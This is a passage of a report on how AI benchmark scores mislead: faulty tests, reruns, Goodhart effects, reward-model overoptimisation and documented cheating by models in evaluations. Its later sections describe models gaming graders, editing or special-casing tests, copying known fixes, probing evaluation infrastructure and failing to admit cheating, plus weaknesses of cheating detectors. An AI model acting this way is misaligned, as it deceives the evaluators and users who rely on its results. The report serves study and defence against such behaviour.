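The 500-task gate shows what such faults do to a comparison. Suppose the tests for 82 of its tasks reject every correct solution, the same number as OpenAI found faulty in SWE-bench Verified. A perfect model would then pass 418 tasks, or 83.6%. If the current version can really solve 80% of the problems and a candidate can solve 77%, and the faulty tasks are neither easier nor harder than the rest, the gate records

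0.80 × 83.6% = 66.9% for the current version

0.77 × 83.6% = 64.4% for the candidate

A real decline of 3 points appears as 2.5. The 82 faulty tasks cost as much to run as the others but provide no information, so the gate is only as sensitive as one with 418 sound tasks. If the two versions' results differ on 10% of the sound tasks, the gate's chance of detecting the decline falls from 69% to 62%.

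The cap may also explain part of a slowdown OpenAI noticed. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the February audit, and 80.9% is close to the maximum if 82 tasks are impossible.

Broken tasks are seldom impossible to pass. The best model had scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, where the maximum would be about 70% if every broken task were impossible. Some of the broken tasks have lenient tests. On others, a model may guess the required detail or have seen the answer in training. GPT-5.2 had apparently seen the answer to at least one of 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

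Lenient tests shrink differences too. If a model really solves a share s of the tasks, the tests reject a share f of correct solutions and accept a share a of wrong ones, its measured score is

s(1 − f) + (1 − s)a

Faulty tests therefore multiply the difference between two models by 1 − f − a. With the rates VentureBeat reported for SWE-Bench Pro, this is 1 − 0.24 − 0.085, or 0.675, so a 3-point decline appears as about 2 points. The formula assumes that the tests have the same error rates for both models. The leading agent fell to fifth place under the stricter tests of Yu and colleagues, which suggests that the error rates often differ between models. When they do, the models' ranking can change as well.

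A test that requires an arbitrary detail can cause a false alarm at a release gate. If the test requires a function named `get_annotation`, and the current version happened to use that name but the candidate didn't, the gate records a loss even though both fixes work. A test that always fails can't cause a false alarm, because both versions fail it.

### Retries and deleted runs

Rerunning tasks to correct for spurious failures can bias the score, depending on which tasks are rerun. *SWE-agent* solved 17.9% of its tasks with one attempt on average and 23.9% with two. A team that reran every failed task and accepted a pass on either attempt would gain 6 points without improving the agent. If it reran failures only for a candidate whose score looked suspiciously low, it could hide a real regression.

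*Accelerate Bench* prevents this by choosing which runs count without regard to their scores. If the infrastructure interrupts a run, the testers leave it unscored and either resume it or start a new one. If a task has more than three completed runs, only the three most recent count. Wrong answers, timeouts and running out of memory still count as the agent's failures.

The rule on memory is fair only if the kill limit leaves some room above normal use. Under Anthropic's original settings, a brief peak in memory use could end a sound attempt, which would have counted as the agent's failure under the rule. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks state both the guaranteed allocation and the kill limit for every task, and set them so that scores at the two levels are the same within noise. For Terminal-Bench, a kill limit of three times the recommended amount met that condition.

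Timeouts are just as ambiguous, because either the agent or the provider may have been slow. *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, counts them as the agent's failures. *Benchmarks as Software* grades whatever the agent had produced by the deadline, and 11.8% of those attempts pass. The weakest agents ran out of time more often than they finished with a wrong answer, so excluding timeouts would have raised their scores the most.

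Deleting runs is riskier than repeating them. Suppose a candidate at the 500-task gate passes 385 tasks, fails 90 and crashes its container on 25 because it now launches programs that need too much memory. If crashes count as failures, it scores 77%, three points below the current version. If the team deletes the crashed runs as infrastructure errors, it scores 81% (385 out of 475) and passes as a slight improvement, even though it will crash for users.

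Software companies have experience with this mistake. Engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes fails at random, and they are tempted to ignore its failures. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (2023) studied the automatic tests for Chromium, the browser on which Google Chrome is based. Existing methods for spotting flaky tests classed 76.2% of the failures caused by real faults as flaky. About a third of the tests that had revealed a real fault had also been flaky in other builds. *230,439 Test Failures Later* (2024) cites a study of Firefox in which crash reports from users rose dramatically when developers ignored flaky failures.

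Reruns don't fully separate random failures from real ones either. A flaky test can fail several times in a row. *230,439 Test Failures Later* cites another study in which the rerun feature of Maven, a common programming tool, confirmed only 23% of flaky failures as flaky. A team can also easily mistake a real decline in an agent for a random failure. If the old version solved a task nine times out of ten and the new one solves it five times out of ten, the new one will often pass on the second try, and the team may dismiss the first failure as bad luck. To notice the change, the team has to keep the first result and count how often each version needs a rerun.

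Infrastructure errors can also affect some agents more than others. In *TerminalWorld*, the harness couldn't install most agents' tools in certain containers, but the harness's own agent, Terminus-2, needed no installation. If testers dropped these tasks only for the agents that had trouble, they would be comparing scores from different sets of tasks. A fair exclusion removes the same tasks for every agent, and testers decide on it before they see the scores.

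A team that leaves tasks out can calculate how much they could change a score. Epoch AI excludes 16 SWE-bench Verified tasks that don't run reliably on its machines. This raises a model's score by at most 3.2 points, which would happen if the model solved every other task and none of these 16. The real effect is probably far smaller, because models in other testers' runs had already solved 11 of them. When 27% of the trials are missing, the possible error is too large to accept, so the team has to repair the machines and run the trials again.

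Faulty tests need a different check. Kim ran every reference solution through its task's tests. This took less than an hour and cost less than a dollar for all 113 tasks, because it needs no model. The check finds broken environments and tests that reject the reference solution. But it can't find a test that requires the name `get_annotation`, since the reference solution uses that name. OpenAI needed engineers, and later investigator agents, to find such faults.

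Repairing a test suite also changes the measurement. The scores of ten model configurations shifted by −3.8 to +9.1 points between the two versions of DeepSWE, partly because of the repairs and partly because the agents ran again. After correcting its tests, a team has to regrade the current model version's saved patches before comparing scores, as it would with a new judge. If the machines or instructions have changed too, both model versions have to attempt the tasks again.

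## What happens when a model is optimised against a score: theory and training experiments

Even when the tests are sound and the grader is consistent, a score that tracked quality well can stop doing so once developers train, choose or adjust models to raise it.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people try to use it for control (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). The usual modern wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind it, all of which can occur in an evaluation program.

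In regressional Goodhart, a score consists of quality plus error, so selecting for high scores also selects for favourable errors. The highest-scoring of 20 versions on a test suite is probably both good and lucky.

In extremal Goodhart, the score follows quality in the ordinary range but not at the extremes. If longer answers are usually better, a judge model may learn to reward length, and training against that judge can produce answers that are far too long. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) mention seeing this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

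In causal Goodhart, quality and a visible feature are correlated because they share a cause. For example, careful programmers may write both sound code and plenty of comments. If a judge rewards comments, a model can raise its score by adding them to bad code.

Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone games the measure. For example, a coding agent can raise its score by deleting a failing test instead of fixing the code. Released models have cheated in similar ways during evaluations.

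### The best of 100 candidates

The regressional effect is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a team scores 100 candidates. Let Q be a candidate's true quality relative to the average, E the error in its score, and S = Q + E the score. Q and E are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. The variances add, so S has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41.

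The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's score is therefore about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.5 units above average. The expected quality of a candidate with score s is

s × Var(Q)/(Var(Q) + Var(E))

With equal variances the fraction is one half, so the winner is really about 1.8 units better than average, which is half its lead in score. A team that could observe quality directly would find a candidate 2.5 units better than average.

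With 1,000 candidates, the winner scores about 4.6, but its true improvement is 2.3. Under these assumptions, stricter selection increasingly exaggerates progress but never makes the chosen model worse.

That changes if the errors have heavy tails, meaning extreme values are much more common than under a normal curve. A very high score is then more likely to come from a huge error than from high quality. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if error and quality are independent and error has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected quality of candidates above a cut-off score falls back to the average as the cut-off rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that among the top candidates, quality can even decline as scores rise.

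A rare but large scoring error can cause this. Suppose one candidate in 100 has found a trick that adds 10 units to its score but is otherwise no better than the rest. A group of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one such candidate, and if it does, one will almost certainly win. The winner's expected quality therefore falls from 1.8 to about 0.8.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people prefer. Most of their tests suggested light tails, though one was ambiguous, and light-tailed scores don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. Capping the score can also limit the damage. With pass-or-fail marks, a model that tricks the grader on one task gains credit for only that task. A benchmark that measures how much faster a program runs has no such limit, because a program that skips the calculation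 may appear thousands of times faster.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Developers can optimise against a score in three ways. They can train the model on it, as OpenAI did with users' feedback for the ChatGPT update it withdrew in April 2025. They can release the highest-scoring of many versions. Or they can leave the model unchanged and tune its prompt or harness. Training can create new behaviour, while choosing among versions can only find behaviour that one of them already has.

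The best-documented dispute about choosing versions by score concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies privately tested many versions there and published only the score of the one they released. In data from January to March 2025, the researchers counted 10 private variants from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4.

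To see how much a company could gain, the researchers submitted two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated the gain from testing more variants, but the paper gives conflicting figures, with about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

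LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it should disappear as new votes arrive. It adds that any company may test privately if there is capacity, and that the identical copies' scores had overlapping confidence intervals. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation treats real differences between variants as luck. LMArena considers helping a company find its best variant one purpose of a benchmark.

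LMArena is right about the identical copies. A 17-point gap between them is unremarkable, because their scores had intervals of roughly ±20 points, which implies a standard error of about 11 if these are 95% intervals. But the same imprecision inflates the score of a variant chosen for scoring highest. If 27 identical variants had scores this uncertain, the top score would be about 21 points too high. More votes per variant would reduce this inflation, and votes cast after the selection would be free of it. LMArena therefore planned to label a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in if the company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel.

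New votes can't show whether a company chose a variant that pleases Arena voters but is no better for other users. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison criticised LMArena's first reply for ignoring the incentive to submit dozens of models and publish only the best result.

Variants of one model tend to fail the same questions, so testing 27 of them gives fewer chances of a lucky score than testing 27 unrelated models. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 variants are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are. They also examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on another public ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, and found that in 391 of them the higher model's lead was too small to be statistically significant, even assuming no private testing. One of the other three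 leads, near the top of the table, would no longer be significant if there had been as few as three hidden variants.

*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that this bias also inflates the top scores on private benchmarks, whose test questions are secret, because the bias comes from sampling noise and not leaked answers.

### Tuning the prompt to the test

The same arithmetic applies inside a company. Suppose a team tries 20 wordings of a system prompt on the 500-task gate, and any two wordings give different results on 10% of tasks. Even if all 20 are as good as the current prompt, the highest-scoring one will beat it by about 1.9 points on average. If all 20 are one point worse, the highest-scoring one will still appear 0.9 points better on average, and the team will release a worse prompt thinking it is an improvement.

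Such a result confuses which prompt did best on the tasks used in the search with how well the prompt that a search returns will do on new tasks, which is what matters to users. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separate the two questions in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. Their method freezes a shortlist of prompts when the search ends, then repeatedly splits a set of tasks that the search never used into two parts. It uses one part to give each prompt a weight and the other to score it. In tests on MMLU-Pro with eleven open-weight models, this sometimes changed the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt was better than the default.

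In the main experiments, a prompt that scores five percentage points higher gets only about 5% more weight, so the weighted result is close to the plain average of the whole shortlist. A team that will deploy only the top prompt could more simply test that prompt on new tasks.

### Training against a reward model

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training makes whatever scored well more likely. Gao and colleagues measured what happens when this goes on for too long. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of its comparisons between pairs of answers.

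They then optimised a GPT-3-type model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy. One method was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. In both cases, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. These formulas fit the gold score R:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

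Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the original model. For best-of-n, d is 1.9 with 100 answers and 2.4 with 1,000. The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it later. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance.

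Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. An explicit penalty on KL divergence had only the same effect as stopping training earlier. Regressional error can't explain the fall in quality, because under it quality still rises with the score. They therefore mainly blame extremal Goodhart. They warn that their models were too weak to game the proxy deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

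The pattern has held up in later work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their new formula, which accounts for how much preference data the proxy was trained on, explains 97% to 99% of the variation.

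Training on data that resembles a benchmark can produce a similarly narrow gain. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but other tasks benefited little. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts marked by a judge model, so the result doesn't support firm conclusions about the live leaderboard.

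### Can a score be safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy could never mislead. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J is the average reward it earns. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the proxy score can never lower the true reward.

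Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning just the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot either always or never cleans a given room. If the robot can also act at random, this proxy can rank a worse policy above a better one. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, earns 0.5 from both the proxy and the true reward, while always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 from the proxy and 1 from the true reward.

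Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. When all such random policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if either the proxy or the true reward gives every policy the same value. So a test suite that leaves out part of what users want cannot be safe against every possible behaviour.

The theorem doesn't show that training will find a harmful behaviour, or how much damage it would do. The definition of hackability also counts excellent behaviour that scores badly, which training on the proxy is unlikely to reach. For a finite set of policies, some useful unhackable proxy does exist, under a condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects. A release gate compares only a few versions, so its score may put none of them in the wrong order, but this isn't guaranteed for any particular suite.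 Skalse and colleagues advise developers to validate a trained model before deployment.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way better suited to a release gate. Given a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a base policy, reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under that policy. If the base policy is the current version, any reward hacking in this sense is a regression.

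### Reasoning training and exploit rates

Companies now use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason through problems before answering, often on mathematics and coding tasks that a program can check. In May 2026, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner) tested whether this training makes models more likely to exploit a score on other tasks. Its test suite has eight settings, three of which involve coding.

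In the data-entry setting, the model has to summarise several articles, but one file is empty. The checking program, which the model can read, requires only an entry of 200 to 500 characters for each file. The model exploits this by inventing a summary for the empty file without mentioning that the article is missing. In two settings based on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the expected answer in one test is wrong, so code that passes every test can't be a correct solution. In a sales setting, the model needs another $45,000 to reach its quota but has only about $30,000 in valid sales. It exploits the task by recording invalid sales.

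The researchers compared four pairs of open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning: DeepSeek V3 and R1, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2, Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B, and two stages of OLMo-3-32B-Think. The exploit rate rose in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. OLMo, whose earlier stage had already been trained on other models' reasoning, had the smallest increase. On average, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

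These are relative increases, so a large percentage can come from a low starting rate. Part of the increase also reflects greater ability, since some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the data-entry task to cheat. Some settings are also ambiguous. For example, one multiple-choice task identifies the wrong answer that will score highest, and a model that picks it may be treating this as an instruction. Still, exploitation increased in models from all four developers, which is good evidence that this training encourages it beyond the training tasks.

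More reasoning at test time had a weaker effect. All six models in that comparison exploited more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model also had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced exploitation.

Two changes to the prompt reduced exploitation in some cases. Allowing models to skip an impossible task cut the exploit rate in data entry to under 3% for every model except Grok, which still exploited 7% of the time. Across the three settings with impossible tasks, this change sharply reduced exploitation by OpenAI's and xAI's models but left the other models' rates unchanged or slightly higher. Telling models not to use the specific exploit reduced the rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. This instruction brought the rate close to zero in the sales setting but helped less with coding.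 A company often couldn't write such an instruction because it wouldn't know the exploit in advance.

This makes faulty tests more dangerous in a release gate. Suppose 82 of the gate's 500 tasks have tests that reject every correct solution, as in the earlier example, and that the model can see those tests. A candidate that passes a fifth of these tasks by special-casing their tests gains 3.3 points, enough to hide a real decline of 3 points.

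### What a held-out grader restores

A grader's mark is evidence of quality only because bad work is less likely to pass than good work. Suppose half of a model's answers are good, and the grader passes 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. Then half of all answers pass, and 90% of those are good. Training against this grader rewards every answer that passes, including the bad ones. If the model learns to get 60% of its bad answers past the same grader without producing more good ones, its pass rate rises from 50% to 75%, but the share of passing answers that are good falls from 90% to 60%.

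A held-out grader is one that developers haven't used for training, selection or tuning, so nothing has favoured answers that exploit its particular errors. In the example with 100 candidates, the winner would be about 1.8 units above average on a second score with a new, independent error, which is its true lead. If a model's score rises on the training grader but not on the held-out one, the model has probably learned to exploit the training grader.

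The two graders' errors have to be independent. Two judge models may both favour long answers or accept the same false claim. If half the variance of the error in the 100-candidate example comes from such shared biases, the winner's lead on the held-out grader is 2.7 units instead of 1.8. A test suite or human readers may therefore be a better check on a judge model than a second judge model.

New tasks and new graders also solve different problems. New tasks correct for a lucky score on the original set, which is enough when a team has only chosen among a few prompts. They don't help if training has taught the model to exploit the grader, because the same exploit will work on the new tasks. A model trained against a grader needs to be tested on new tasks with a different grader.

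The held-out score becomes less independent each time a team uses it to choose a version of the model. If the team rejects versions until one passes the held-out grader, it is also selecting for that grader's errors. The team can slow this by using the held-out grader only on final versions and not showing its individual marks to the people who train the model. Eventually the team needs new tasks and new human marks.

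## Cheating seen in evaluation runs

Several organisations have searched transcripts of their evaluation runs for signs that models exploited the scoring, which they usually call cheating. The word describes the solution and doesn't necessarily imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

### o3 in METR's tests

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, from June 2025, is mainly about o3, a reasoning model that METR tested before OpenAI released it. METR found cheating in 39 of 128 runs (30.4%) on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, some of which ask for a program that runs as fast as possible. The rate was much lower on HCAST, a larger set with many tasks marked pass or fail, where METR found cheating in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%).

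All 39 RE-Bench cases came from three tasks. On one, which asked for a faster script, o3 cheated in all 21 runs. METR suspects that RE-Bench had more cheating because models can see the whole scoring function, though its tasks may also be harder, and the scaffolds differ. A cheating rate from one set of tasks is therefore weak evidence of the rate on another.

In some runs, o3 altered the grader, for example by replacing the scoring program with one that always gave full marks. In others, it retrieved the answer. When the task was to write fast code for a calculation, o3's code returned the result the grader had already calculated for comparison and disabled a step the grader needed to time the code properly.

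METR asked o3 whether one of its cheating plans was in line with the user's intention, and it answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks, it consistently answered that its actions were acceptable. On the task where o3 cheated most, none of the instructions METR tried came close to stopping the behaviour. It planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when told not to cheat, 70% when told not to reward hack, and 95% when told to use only methods the designer probably intended. METR ran each wording only 20 times, so these differences could all be chance. People who attempted METR's tasks could earn more for a higher score, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

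### Copied answers and tricked graders

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, searched the transcripts of its past evaluations for cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman divide what it found into two categories. In solution contamination, the model gets information that improperly reveals the answer. In grader gaming, the model satisfies the automatic grader without doing the intended task.

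Most of the successful solution contamination came through the internet. CAISI found that on Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, GPT-5 used a published solution three times and o3 did so once. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 solved two tasks after reading a later version of the code that already contained the bug fix.

On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed five tasks by removing checks from the code or writing special cases for the tests. One task was to fix a bug that made a check fail, but o4-mini disabled the check instead. On CVE-Bench, agents have to exploit a particular security flaw, but the grader checks only for the effect, such as a server that stops responding. Several models overloaded the server instead of exploiting the flaw.

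This happened in 4.8% of the CVE-Bench logs. Other kinds of successful cheating had rates between 0.1% and 0.3%. CAISI describes all these rates as lower bounds. The models and number of attempts differed between benchmarks.

Failed attempts were much more common. Models edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, for example, but the harness restores those files before grading. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model AISI tested for cheating in its security evaluations attempted it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. AISI reviews transcripts by hand and believes no undetected cheating has inflated its published results. Some of those attempts could have passed on a less secure harness.

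Looking up an answer during a test is different from having seen it in training. A benchmark written after a model's training can't have leaked into its training data, but the model can still find the answers online. Blocking the internet prevents this but doesn't remove what the model has memorised. CAISI's *Background* mentions that Scale AI, another evaluator, blocked access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, and saw performance fall by about 15%.

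*AgentSeal*, an audit posted on a forum, estimates that about 75% of the reference fixes for SWE-Bench Pro are in the projects' public code, but public availability doesn't prove that models were trained on them. The audit also found 234 matches elsewhere online but couldn't date them, so some may have appeared after the models were trained.

### Cursor's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Cursor sells an AI coding tool and trains its own model, Composer. In June 2026, its researcher Jain published *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, which used a model to check 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-Bench Pro. The checking model, which was not shown which runs had passed, classified 63% of Opus's successful solutions as retrieving the known fix. Opus had found the fix on the public web in 57% of all runs, and in the history of code changes stored with the task in 9%.

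Sometimes the agent could tell from the environment that a fix already existed. In a task from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, the agent tried to reproduce a bug from 2019, but the test machine had a later version of the program without the bug. The agent inferred that somebody had fixed the bug and looked for the fix.

Cursor then reran the benchmarks with the later history removed and internet access restricted to package downloads. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 fell by less than a percentage point.

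The 63% figure includes tasks that Opus could solve without a retrieved fix. Opus passed about 637 tasks in the open harness, about 400 of them with a retrieved fix, but its score fell by only about 103 tasks. If those 103 were all tasks with a retrieved fix, Opus could solve about three-quarters of the problems whose answers it had copied.

Even the 14-point drop may overstate how much help Opus got with the programming. OpenAI found that some of the benchmark's tests require details that the description leaves out. A copied fix contains those details, so it can pass tests that a correct fix the model worked out itself might fail. The restrictions also block legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation.

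Still, the effect is large enough to change comparisons between models. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 Max led Opus 4.6 Max by 14.8 points in the open harness and 6.0 points in the restricted one. Composer 2.5 fell from ninth of the 18 configurations to last.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It competes with other developers' coding products, and Jain uses the audit to argue for benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own. But the results also reflect badly on Cursor, because its own model, Composer, had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro. Jain gives no error rate for the model that classified the transcripts, so the 63% is less certain than the change in scores.

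CAIS independently found agents taking fixes from the stored history and the web on SWE-Bench Pro, and changed its version to prevent this. Superconductor, another company that tests coding agents, caught Composer 2.5 copying the reference fix in a test on its own code. Neither measured how much the cheating raised scores on SWE-Bench Pro, so the estimate of its effect relies on Cursor's runs. The effect also depends on the prompt, as Jain saw more attempts to cheat when the instructions told the model to keep working without stopping.

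### Tasks that a model can pass only by cheating

Another way to measure cheating is to give models tasks with no honest solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes existing coding tasks and alters their tests to contradict the written description. For example, if the description asks for a function that recognises prime numbers, an altered test may require the function to reject 7. The instructions tell the model to follow the description and, in the strictest version, to stop and report a faulty test. A correct solution fails the altered tests, so the share of tasks that a model passes is its cheating rate.

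One version of the tests changed a single expected result. The other added a test that contradicted an existing one, so the same input had to produce two different outputs. On tasks from SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 passed 76% of the first version and 54% of the second. On LiveCodeBench tasks with one changed result, it passed 2.9%.

The researchers checked that the 349 SWE-bench tasks were impossible by running the original fix and an empty one, and removing any task that either one passed. They couldn't do this for the 103 LiveCodeBench tasks, which had no standard solutions.

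The models used four methods:

- They edited the tests, despite an instruction not to.
- They wrote special cases that returned the expected output only for the test's input.
- They kept count of how often the test called the function and changed the answer accordingly.
- They returned an object that counted as equal to any value.

Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly cheated by editing the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider mix of methods. Making the test files read-only therefore reduced cheating more in some models than in others. Hiding the tests cut the cheating rate to almost zero but also lowered scores on the original tasks.

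Prompts had a much larger effect here than in METR's experiment. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, the strictest prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, though o3 still cheated 33% of the time. One likely reason is that this prompt told the model what to do instead of cheating, while METR mostly told o3 only what to avoid. On SWE-bench, letting a model flag a faulty task and quit cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9%, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's much less.

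These rates come from tasks that can't be solved honestly, so they don't predict how often models cheat on ordinary tasks. A model can also pass such a task without cheating. When the tests were hidden, few solutions passed, and most of those seemed to pass because their code tried to handle unexpected cases. A release gate can still include some impossible tasks to give warning of cheating. If a candidate passes none of 50, its true cheating rate on such tasks could still be about 7%, by the same calculation as for a regression suite with no failures.

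AISI once misconfigured a security evaluation and accidentally made the task impossible. The model tried to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure by writing and running code on an outside service, which set off a security alert. The attempt failed, but it shows why evaluators need to secure the harness as well as the grader.

### Errors in detecting cheating

Long transcripts take people too much time to read, so evaluators use models to find suspicious runs. ImpossibleBench is a good test of these detectors because nearly all the passing runs are known to be cheating. On LiveCodeBench, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 caught 86% to 89% of them. On the more complicated SWE-bench tasks, Sonnet caught only 42% to 50% and Opus 57% to 65%. In one missed case, an agent kept behaviour it was supposed to replace, and the detector accepted its explanation that this was for "backward compatibility".

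*EvilGenie* (2025) compared several methods of detecting cheating on coding tasks. It found that judge models were highly effective in unambiguous cases and that held-out tests, which check the code on cases the agent hasn't seen, added little. Together with ImpossibleBench's results, this suggests that judges have the most trouble with cheating that looks like a plausible design choice.

METR compared two methods of detecting cheating in runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One flagged unusually high scores, and the other used a model to read the transcripts. Both methods found two cases, the transcript review alone found two more, and the score check alone found one. If the methods miss cases independently, both missed about one more. Five cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but METR concluded that its published counts could be significantly too low.

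Each method also flagged many runs that involved no cheating, so METR used them only to choose transcripts for people to read. CAISI used its flags for successful cheating the same way. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three models read each transcript along with a list of known exploits, the task's score and its intended solution. CAISI reported a case when the models' average confidence was at least 5 out of 10. Knowing the intended solution made the models much more reliable on security puzzles, where they had often mistaken a legitimate method for a shortcut.

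Penalizing flagged runs automatically, without human review, can distort the comparison between versions at a release gate. In the earlier 500-task example, the current version passes 400 tasks honestly, and the candidate passes 380 honestly and 20 by cheating. Suppose a detector catches 60% of cheating and wrongly flags 5% of honest passes. If the gate fails every flagged run, the current version falls to 380 passes and the candidate to 369. The measured decline is then 2.2 percentage points, although the real decline in honest passes is 4 points. If the team screens only the candidate because its score looked suspicious, the measured decline is 6.2 points.

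Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. In AISI's tests, models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and described these attempts as wrong less than half the time. Reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, also missed many attempts because models often didn't mention the cheating there. METR had better results with o3 in 2025, when a classifier correctly identified reasoning about reward hacking in the cases that people checked. But METR saw only 25 of the 2,752 chains of thought, including the 15 highest-scoring ones, so this doesn't show how many cases the classifier missed.

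### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Evaluators who find cheating still have to decide how to score it. METR (2026) faced this problem in June, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

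| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining runs are representative of the discarded ones |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Finding the exploit shows the ability that the task was meant to test |

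METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that this rule puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. Under the other two rules, Sol would be far ahead.

A simplified example shows how a few runs can have such a large effect. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at eight-hour tasks. It passes three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the team discards those runs and 70% if they count as successes. If the odds of success halve each time the length of a task doubles, the horizon is eight hours multiplied by those odds:

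failure: 8 × 3/7 = 3.4 hours

discard: 8 × 3/3 = 8 hours

success: 8 × 7/3 = 18.7 hours

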